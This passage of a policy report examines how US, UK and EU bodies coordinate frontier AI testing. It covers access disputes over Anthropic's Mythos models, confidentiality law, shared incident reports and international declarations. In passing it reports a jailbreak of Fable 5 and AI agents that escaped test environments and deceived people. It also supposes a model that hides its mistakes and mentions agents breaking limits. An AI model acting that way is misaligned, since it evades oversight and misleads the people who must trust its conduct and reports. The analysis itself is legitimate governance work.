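The US centre has instructions to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The AI Office regulates some of those companies, and ECAT helps the Commission enforce a platform law against others. The heads of government disagree too. In September 2026 Burnham told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports. Britain also keeps some distance from the EU. It wants to be an "honest broker", a different role from that of the EU, which has regulated technology more strictly (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

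Governments can cooperate on testing even when they use the results differently, because they all need accurate measurements. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in six of ten attempts. An American official might use the figure to decide which networks to repair first, and a European official might use it to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. A wrong figure would mislead both officials. This is probably why the US and UK institutes could still publish a joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

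Agreement is much harder when a shared document specifies what should follow from a result. Unlike advice on method, such as running each task ten times, a rule against releasing a model that succeeds three times in ten governs products, and the AI Office could cite it against an American developer that ignored it. The international network's best-practice document avoids this problem by leaving out the interpretation of results.

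Even advice on evaluation methods can have legal effects in Europe. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. If the US centre helps to write a better method, the AI Office can reasonably expect signatories to use it, so the centre's work would raise a European requirement. An official who read the centre's instructions strictly might refuse to contribute for that reason. But American companies that sell in the EU have to satisfy the AI Office anyway, and a method their own government helped to write is likely to suit them better than one written without its help.

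### Unequal access: the Mythos and Fable case

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, which used it to repair their own systems under Project Glasswing. The UK institute had evaluated the model before the launch. On 1 June, the institute was still the only known body outside the US with access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting.

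The EU had to negotiate for access to AI models. By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without any specific talks on access, whereas OpenAI had offered its new model without being asked, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA could not start until the EU had arranged secure access. The EU and Anthropic also had to agree on how much of European systems the company could see while ENISA used the model. Anthropic had also told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

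On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the US and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

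The reason for the order is disputed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that officials acted after Amazon told them of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, something other public models could also do. According to a separate report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim rests on a single source and that the government's letter is not public.

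National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export controls normally govern the transfer of an identifiable item, such as a machine or a file. Mythos's trained parameters stayed in the US, and foreigners only sent the model questions over the internet. Hoefer asks whether the export is the parameters, each answer or the capability. If each answer counts, a British evaluator who runs a thousand test questions on an American server is receiving exports from the US, and the US government can stop the test at any time.

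The European Commission warned on 14 June that the US export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 2026). On 26 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, eased the controls for a list of trusted partners. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July.

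It is unclear whether the controls interrupted any foreign testing. The UK institute had tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so it had finished at least some of its work by 12 June. Its British staff were foreign nationals under the order, so any tests still running should have stopped, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has said that they did. The institute later published findings on how Mythos 5 behaved, though these do not establish when it ran the model. ENISA did not have access at the time. The controls complicated the EU's negotiations, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the controls ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

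The clearest interruption to British testing came on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. No legal order is known to have required this. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report. On 24 September Politico reported a White House request to withhold new models from the institute. Mint attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic has not explained its decision, so the link to the request is probable but unproven.

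| Model, with its 2026 release | In the US | UK institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected companies and government departments had access | Tested it before the launch | No access; received an offer in late May |
| Claude Fable 5, June | The government helped test its safeguards before the launch | Helped test its safeguards before the launch | No known test |
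| Claude Mythos 5, June | Listed companies and agencies could use it from 26 June | Has tested it, on unknown dates | Was testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Approved organisations had access | No test before release; later access unconfirmed | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI submitted it for government review | Tested it before release | Had access about a week after release |

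According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the agency, ENISA, waited about a week for OpenAI's Astra but five months from the first announcement of Anthropic's Mythos. American policy therefore does not explain the whole delay, and the companies' own choices and the EU's preparations must have mattered too.

The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Attackers could use a model that finds unknown flaws, and each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. But other countries run much of the same software. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. If American agencies alone had known of such a flaw, they could have repaired their own websites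 while British hospitals stayed exposed.

The US dropped its request after a few weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. A more lasting remedy could build on Lutnick's June letter, which exempted named organisations from needing a licence. A future list could include allied governments' testing bodies, so their evaluators could keep testing a model even if the US restricted it for everyone else.

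The EU can also use the law to obtain access, though with less certainty than its officials have implied. In May a Commission spokesman said the Commission would "ensure" access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA gained access five weeks after those powers began. The Commission has not said whether the powers were the reason, as Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* points out. The AI Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and a developer that supplies only American organisations could argue that it has not done so. A company could also receive a European order to provide access and an American order forbidding it.

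### What confidentiality rules allow

A tester with full access may still have to keep the results secret. The full terms of developers' voluntary agreements with the US centre and the UK institute are not public, but they evidently can permit some sharing, since the UK institute passed its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its American counterpart in 2024. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. A developer can remove most of these difficulties by consenting to disclosure or by sending the same report to both institutes.

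If American evaluators use secret knowledge of weapons to test a model, the agency that classified the result must approve its release to a foreign government, even when there is consent to share it. Britain has an advantage because its intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets with American ones for decades. The EU and the US have had an agreement since 2007 to protect each other's classified information, but it does not require either side to share any.

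Article 78 of the AI Act governs what the AI Office may disclose. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and its own investigations. It also lets the Commission exchange confidential information when necessary with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU, if an arrangement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality.

Neither the US centre nor the UK institute is a regulator, so it is doubtful whether this exception covers them. Ofcom would qualify more easily, but it does not test frontier models. Suppose a developer's Model Report describes a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a model on sale in London. Article 78 leaves room for cross-border warnings, so the AI Office could probably tell the UK institute that the model has a serious weakness. Sending the prompt and the developer's test records would be harder to justify.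 The quickest solution would be to ask the developer to send them.

ECAT's casework falls under Article 84 of the DSA, which forbids officials, auditors and experts from disclosing professional secrets they learn while applying the law. The article has no provision for sharing them with foreign regulators. ECAT could explain to Ofcom how it creates test accounts for fictional teenagers, but it could not normally pass on the contents of TikTok's internal files. Joint work on methods is therefore possible, but a joint investigation of a company would be difficult without its agreement.

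### Would developers tell a voluntary tester less?

One argument against sharing more is that developers speak openly to the UK institute because it cannot punish them. If the institute passed everything to the AI Office, developers might tell it less.

The risk of a fine can discourage a company from telling a safety institute about problems with its models. An imaginary company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If its engineers notice that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, and its lawyers see a 2% chance that telling the institute will lead to the highest fine, the expected cost of telling it is €12 million. The institute's advice could be worth less than that to the company, so the lawyers might recommend silence.

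This reasoning does not apply to facts the company has to report anyway. A signatory of the Code must tell the AI Office about a serious incident and justify its decision to release a model, so companies would be no less candid with the institute if it shared the same facts. But they might withhold unfinished material, such as an unexplained result or an engineer's doubt about a safeguard, if they expected the institute to share it. Such material can direct testers to a problem before it causes harm.

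No published study seems to compare what AI developers tell voluntary testers with what they tell regulators. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, credits its access to "trusted relationships", but he has an interest in defending the voluntary system. Anthropic showed Mythos to the UK institute months before it let ENISA use the model. The gap may reflect greater openness with voluntary testers, but the EU's slow security arrangements and the need for American permission could also explain it.

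OpenAI, however, cooperated despite the prospect of fines. It offered the Commission a model in May, less than three months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and gave ENISA access to Astra after those powers took effect. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and a company can share a model without discussing its own doubts about it.

Aviation provides better evidence. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. A federal regulation bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using these reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The FAA collected the reports itself at first, but handed the task to NASA so that pilots would trust the system. Regulators had practical reasons to protect pilots who reported candidly, though a large company with lawyers may respond differently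 from a pilot who fears losing a licence.

The argument is plausible enough to justify keeping informal conversations private, but it is a weak reason to withhold finished test results from other governments, particularly since the UK institute already publishes unflattering findings and developers still work with it.

### Missing counterparts

A request for joint guidance has to go to someone, and the three governments have divided the work differently.

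| Work | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | US centre | UK institute | AI Office, with a cyber testing capacity planned for 2027 |
| Enforcing duties on frontier models | No federal equivalent | No equivalent | AI Office |
| Studying platforms' algorithms for a regulator | No federal equivalent | Ofcom | ECAT |
| Enforcing rules on platforms' risks | No comparable federal law | Ofcom | The Commission's DSA staff |
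| Advising on cyber defence | CISA and the NSA | National Cyber Security Centre | ENISA |

No US agency does ECAT's work. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, but no general federal law makes a video platform assess how its feed affects teenagers or elections. Such a law would also face constitutional objections, because the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected speech. An American official who helped ECAT write guidance on recommender systems would have no similar US programme in which to use it.

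Ofcom, ECAT's closest British partner, is a regulator with its own investigators, whereas ECAT only advises a regulator, the European Commission. Ofcom can demand information from a company and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's technical staff could discuss test methods with ECAT's, but the Commission's enforcement staff would have to join any discussion of what counts as a breach.

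The Mythos case exposed a similar mismatch on frontier models. ENISA, which works mainly on cyber defence, gained the EU's practical experience of the model, but the UK institute's usual partner in the international network is the AI Office. Unless ENISA passes on what it learns, British evaluators and the AI Office could compare methods without having tested the same model.

Other organisations can fill some of the gaps. US universities can study recommender systems with ECAT, and the DSA gives researchers outside the EU a way to get platform data for studying risks within it. These researchers cannot commit the US government to anything, but they can improve methods that European and British regulators use. For frontier models, national security agencies have a record of writing cyber advice together. The hardest gap to fill is official American support for guidance on subjects such as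 media pluralism, because no US body is responsible for providing it.

### Staff, money and political turnover

The US centre's annual funding is about an eighth of the UK institute's, and the gap is widening. In October Britain announced £100 million (about $134 million) for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, more than thirteen times the US centre's current annual funding of $10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab credits worth up to £200 million for using their models.

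In a joint project, the partner with fewer people has to choose between doing its share and doing its other work. If both institutes need four weeks of a biologist's time to review a test, the one with two biologists gives up a much larger share of its biologists' time than the one with ten. They can still cooperate because the US centre has things that Britain cannot buy, such as close contact with American security agencies, while the UK institute can supply more of the staff and software.

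Frequent changes of personnel damage informal arrangements more than formal ones. The US centre has lost two directors in 2026, and Britain has broken up the department its institute belonged to. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to a minister in July asking for clarity about the new arrangements. A foreign official trying to agree a joint test that week would have needed the same clarity.

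Officials also move to the companies that governments test. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. In a later letter, Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and large technology companies. Testing bodies need people who understand how developers work, so banning such moves would harm their work. But a developer may hesitate to share secrets with an official who could join a competitor next year, and a foreign government may wonder whose interests the official serves.

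Written methods are more likely than personal understandings to outlast a change of director. Institutes can keep using Inspect after the people who chose it have left, but the dialogue between the AI Office and the US centre seems to have lapsed without producing a shared tool.

### The limits of a young measurement science

These governments would struggle to write a lasting rule about dangerous capabilities because the tests go out of date so quickly. This would be true even if they agreed on their aims, shared every model and kept the same staff for ten years.

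On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it took the institute five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it, and the institute said the test "was solved the first time we used it". The newer model needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

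A test that the best models pass no longer shows how capable they are. The institute suspected that the models could do more than it had measured. It also saw them carry out original security research on their own for the first time. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. An attacker might therefore find a real company harder to break into.

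Officials may take longer to agree on guidance than developers take to release more capable models. The members of the international network published their areas of agreement in February 2026 and their first best-practice document five months later, in July. If they had spent those months agreeing that a model becomes dangerous when it passes a particular test, new models might have passed it before the document appeared.

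Testing a model only a few times adds to the problem. If a model succeeds on its only attempt, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. More attempts would narrow the range, but long simulations take time and computing power, and testers often have only a few weeks before a release. Two institutes could each run the same simulation once, carefully, and get opposite results.

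Governments can still agree on how to report results, and the network's members have largely done so. For a test like Zero Energy, an institute could state how long the model took, whether anyone was defending the target network and which safeguards were on. Those details would remain useful after every new model had passed the test, because a later evaluator could compare GPT-6.2 Astra's five hours with the next model's time even if both scored 100%.

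## Ways to make the guidance consistent, and the case for and against

Governments can make their guidance on AI risk progressively more consistent by sharing a vocabulary, sharing test methods, recognising one another's test results, or issuing one common text. Agreeing on a vocabulary takes only officials' time, but accepting another country's test in place of one's own can require a treaty.

### Four degrees of consistency

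| Degree | How governments would do it | Who has the authority | What changes for a developer | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Officials compare documents and match their terms | The bodies themselves, except for terms defined in law | It can describe a risk once and reuse the description | NIST and Singapore's comparison of their AI guidance |
| Shared test methods | Experts agree how to run a test and report the result | The institutes for advice; standards organisations for formal standards | It can run one test for several authorities | The OECD's guidelines for testing chemicals |
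| Mutual recognition | Each authority accepts tests done under the other's rules | Governments; for the EU, the Commission negotiates and the Council approves | It need not repeat a test for each market | The EU-US agreement on inspecting medicine factories |
| One common text | Authorities negotiate a document and each adopts it | The bodies for advice; legislatures for duties | It can keep one set of procedures | The international guidelines for medicines |

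The usual tool for sharing vocabulary is a **crosswalk**, a table that matches the terms and requirements of one document with those of another. NIST and Singapore's digital regulator published one in 2023. A company that has followed the American framework can use it to see which Singaporean checks it has already done.

A crosswalk needs to record partial matches. For example, the EU's Code of Practice covers some breaches that the American incident practices do not count as "control incidents". If a crosswalk treated the two categories as equivalent, some companies would miss a European deadline.

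The chemical industry shows how shared testing methods can lead to mutual recognition of results. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed the OECD's test guidelines and rules of good practice. Governments also inspect the laboratories. The international network of AI institutes has started on similar guidelines for AI with its best-practice document. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan to certify British testing firms would be a step towards inspecting AI testers in the same way.

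Recognition is slow without that groundwork. The EU and the US signed an agreement in 1998 to let each side rely on the other's inspections of medicine factories. The part on medicines did not work in practice until 2017, after the two sides had revised it and begun to assess each other's inspectors. It took American regulators until 2019 to recognise every member state's inspectors of human medicines.

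For frontier models, only the EU could currently recognise the others' tests in place of compulsory ones, because it is the only one of the three that requires developers to evaluate their models. The AI Office can already consider a British report that a developer submits as evidence, without a treaty, because it still makes its own decision. It would have to check what the test was for. According to AISI, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators to begin by establishing which decision their work will inform and what result would change it. An American test that helps officials choose a model's first users may not be enough to decide whether the risk of a public release is acceptable.

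Drug regulators have gone as far as writing common guidelines. Authorities and companies from the EU, Japan and the US have worked on these together since 1990, covering matters such as clinical trials. Each authority then adopts the guidelines under its own law, and the US regulator publishes them as non-binding guidance. The same text can therefore have different legal force in different places, which would suit the US centre and the AI Office.

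The equivalent attempt for AI has gone badly. According to the Centre for Future Generations, governments and companies agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and confirm them in Paris the following February. The Paris summit produced none. Olson wrote in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that about 60 countries signed a vague 799-word statement that dealt more with economic opportunity than with safety. The US refused to sign and complained about excessive regulation. Britain also refused, because it thought the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance.

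### The argument for common guidance

The case for common guidance rests on four premises:

1. The same models reach the American, British and European markets.
2. Separate guidance wastes developers' effort or lets them choose the easiest rules.
3. The bodies' evidence is comparable, so one government can use another's.
4. Governments can agree without lowering the level of protection.

Most broad releases make the same models available in the US, the UK and the EU, which is a reason to make the guidance consistent. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to American organisations, is an exception, but it does little to weaken this argument. Foreign governments benefit most from American test results when they cannot run the model themselves, because attackers may still use it against their networks.

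The premise is weaker for online platforms. The same company may run a video service in all three markets, but users in Madrid and Manchester see different videos, in different languages and under different laws. ECAT and Ofcom could use the same method to test the service's feed, but each would need its own results.

Suppose a cyber test takes 20 staff-days to run, and each report to a government takes another five. Three separate tests with three reports would take 75 staff-days. Sharing one test would cut the total to 35, and merging the three reports into one would cut it to 25. If these proportions are roughly right, developers would get most of the benefit from shared methods and mutual recognition of results, even without a common text.

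The fear that companies will choose the easiest rules is less convincing while only the EU has binding ones. A developer that sells in Europe must obey the AI Act whatever American guidance it prefers. It can ignore voluntary guidance, but it could also ignore a voluntary text signed by all three governments.

Some duplication is useful too. If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a weakness, and their methods are different enough for the misses to be independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If they use the same method and tend to miss the same weaknesses, the chance stays close to 30%. Some people therefore object that common guidance would end useful experimentation. In 2024 the US and UK institutes used different sets of cyber challenges and got different rankings of o1, which gave readers a reason not to trust either ranking too much. Institutes could keep this benefit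 by agreeing on a small core of tests and a way of reporting them, and adding whatever other tests they like.

The premise that the evidence is comparable is only partly true. The American and British estimates for GLM-5.2 were compatible, but the US government keeps its main cyber benchmark secret, so nobody outside the evaluation process can catch a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

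Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They do not depend on developers for money, and they already have secure premises and suitable staff. Security agencies would still make the final decision. Her plan covers only the US, but it would give foreign officials a reason to trust the American result even if they could not see the test. It would also add time and cost to a review that can last at most 30 days.

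ECAT's evidence on how services treat their users is harder to combine with the institutes' evidence on models.

Agreeing on a common text could lower protection if the text acts as a maximum as well as a minimum. If it is only a minimum, the EU can keep its reporting deadlines and Britain can keep testing for dangers that the US centre does not list. But if a company can satisfy the law just by following the text, the text becomes a maximum in practice, because the company does not have to do anything it leaves out.

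Critics worry that a text needing everyone's consent will be only as strong as its most reluctant signatory allows. The Paris statement of 2025 supports this worry, but it also shows that even a weak text may not win everyone's agreement, since Britain found it too vague and did not sign. The network's members set no threshold rather than agree on a weak one. Governments that want a threshold will probably have to agree on it in a smaller group and let others join later.

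Early agreement may also commit governments to immature methods. ISO, the international standards organisation, reviews its standards at least every five years, but OpenAI's models solved the UK institute's hardest cyber test the first time the institute used it. A standard that named that test would have been out of date immediately. The objection applies much less to rules for reporting results. Governments could agree on those rules now and set any threshold to expire unless they renew it.

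### International standards

Experts can write AI standards through two sets of organisations. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint committee on AI. In 2023 it issued ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company meets them, but the standard does not define how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous.

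At the Commission's request, the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The Act also allows such standards for general-purpose models, so a standard could eventually become a firmer way to show compliance than the Code of Practice.

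This route has a political advantage, because the US centre has been told to take part in setting international standards. Its aim is American "dominance" of them, so its experts would promote their own drafts, as European delegates also do. The British Standards Institution has remained a member of CEN and CENELEC since Brexit, so British experts can take part in the European work. A text that began in ISO could become a European standard if the Commission agreed that it covered the Act's requirements.

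The disadvantage of formal standards is that they take a long time to produce. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026), the late arrival of standards was one of the reasons the EU gave for postponing its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. It delayed some of these duties by 16 months and others by two years. If the duties for frontier models had depended on a finished standard in the same way, the AI Office might still be waiting to enforce them. Formal standards suit methods that institutes have already used for a year or two better than new ones.

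### A common incident report

A common incident report may be the easiest proposal to carry out. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the AI Office began sending legally binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. American and British officials presumably need the same facts.

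Drug companies already report side effects in an electronic format that European, American and Japanese authorities developed together. Only the format is shared, so laws and deadlines can differ. For AI incidents, governments could build on the common reporting framework that the OECD proposed in February 2025.

For a frontier model, the form could record the date of discovery, the version of the model, the limits an agent broke, the systems it reached and whether anyone had told it to. It should also record whether the model was already on sale. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether European enforcement covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. With this information, each authority could see whether its own rules applied.

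A developer could tick a box to let the recipient share the report with named foreign bodies, which would settle many confidentiality questions in advance. Some developers would leave the box empty because they fear fines, but a company that already has to report the same breach to the AI Office has little to lose by ticking it.

### Who should do which part of the work

In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations suggested that the EU's AI Office concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new, more scientific institution, perhaps a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. It doubted that the office could win developers' trust as a scientific partner while also enforcing the law against them.

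One argument for this proposal is the AI Office's small staff, with only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU's planned cyber testing capacity would be a modest version of the same idea. A separate laboratory would still need a way to obtain models, and if it relied on goodwill, it could end up in the same position as the UK institute.

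Institutes could also specialise across borders. In the network's third joint test, Singapore led on fraud and Britain led on cyber-attacks. Specialisation suits the development of methods, because institutes can use good methods developed elsewhere. It is riskier for testing new models. If the EU had relied on the UK institute for all its cyber tests in September 2026, the dispute over access would have left both without results. Each government that has to make decisions about models therefore needs some evaluators of its own.

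The UK coordinates the network, and a permanent secretariat could take over the routine work. It could track the current version of each document, run a shared library of results and remind members which questions they had promised to answer. The drug regulators' council has a permanent secretariat in Geneva for this kind of work. A few permanent staff would also have helped in 2026, when two of the network's main members were reorganising their institutes. Opponents of international regulation might see the secretariat as a first step towards a global regulator, so its founding document would need to limit it to technical and clerical work.

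Canada has a more ambitious plan. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that its prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates the work of financial regulators and reviews whether its members carry out its recommendations, but it cannot force them to. A similar board for AI would suit countries with different laws, though peer pressure would have little effect on a government that did not join. The research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have asked EU leaders to back the Canadian plan.

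The proposal that comes closest to linking ECAT with the institutes would coordinate work within the Commission. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who studied how the DSA and the AI Act apply to ChatGPT, wants the Commission's DSA enforcement team and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. As Uuk summarises her analysis, the DSA should be the main framework for risks from the product's design and use, such as those to elections and minors, and the AI Act should cover the model.

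Such a matrix could have a row for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. One column would hold the AI Office's evidence on how often the model gives such answers, and another would hold ECAT's evidence on how the service reaches teenagers and what they see. Each law would still have its own test for a breach. Böswald notes that a model provider's documents under the AI Act can inform a platform's DSA assessment but cannot replace it.

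Presumably, the AI Office could then bring ECAT's scientists to the network's meetings on subjects they know, such as tests with simulated users. A formal seat for ECAT would add little, because most of the network's work concerns models that ECAT does not examine.

### The call by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) at the United Nations. The joint statement contains three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should build on existing arrangements and consider founding a global body that could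 set standards, help verify that developers meet them, and convene governments when models reach certain levels of capability.

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the US, China, Britain and France were missing. Of the ten members of the network of AI institutes, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU were represented.

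Støre compared the proposed institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb said he and Støre would prefer a similar body within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN's involvement. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, adds that Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take it up, because they are more focused than the UN.

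The comparison with the IAEA is limited because AI models are harder to check than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can weigh the material and compare the amount with a country's records, but anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them and leave the original intact. Testers also still get different scores for the same ability. Computing power is easier to check because training a model requires large data centres. The groups that back Canada's board want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. An international body would need the same capacity.

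The statement is not binding and leaves the capability thresholds to later negotiations. Governments failed to agree on such thresholds between the Seoul and Paris summits, so that part of the plan is the most likely to stall. The US centre, the UK institute and the AI Office could act on the demand for common standards and shared incident reports without waiting for a new institution.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the statement, and its head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, has defended the idea since. Virkkunen acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation, but argued that regulation that supports innovation creates the trust that innovation depends on. She pointed to agents that had escaped their test environments and deceived people that summer, and called for closer cooperation among national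 AI safety organisations. Within the EU, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's political group, has criticised the Commission, saying that enforcement of the AI Act was not at the level he would like.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He said AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle its growth. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports him as saying that the US would watch AI through the Department of Justice and continue to lead safely and responsibly. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes him as saying that the people who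 now warn about AI are those who exaggerated the danger of climate change.

Trump's dismissal of the warnings is hard to reconcile with the incidents that American companies have reported. His concern about losing the American lead over China is more substantial, because an institution that slowed only its own members would put them at a disadvantage. Supporters of the call can reply that this is a reason to include both countries, and Stubb has said that guardrails would be in the interest of both. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the UN that same week to ask for oversight. The administration was therefore refusing rules that two of the leading American developers wanted.

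The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative and called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He also encouraged AI safety institutes to engage with the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The institutes could do this with little effort, and it would let countries without their own evaluators learn from the institutes.

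### The Paris Call

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted talks with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers that produced another declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It focuses more on test methods than on new institutions. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating and managing risk, using the work of the network of AI institutes. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They promised to improve early warnings of serious incidents and to study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

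Such a repository would put shared test methods into practice. If Anthropic and OpenAI both reported the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the state of the safeguards in the same format, outsiders could compare their models without access to either. The repository's value would depend on what the companies classed as sensitive. A developer could publish its reassuring results and withhold a worrying one by claiming it was too dangerous to release, so the repository should at least record that the withheld test took place.

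The declaration began without the US, the UK or the EU, whose bodies would do much of the testing. Six countries signed at first, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. (Global News also counted Japan.) Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the talks, but neither country signed. The list of participants included no official EU representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

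Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, agrees with what the declaration asks for but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. "It doesn't work," he told Global News of the industry's voluntary standards (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. However, a company's promise to use a standard format can apply wherever the company operates, so American developers could adopt the same format as European ones even if their government never signs.

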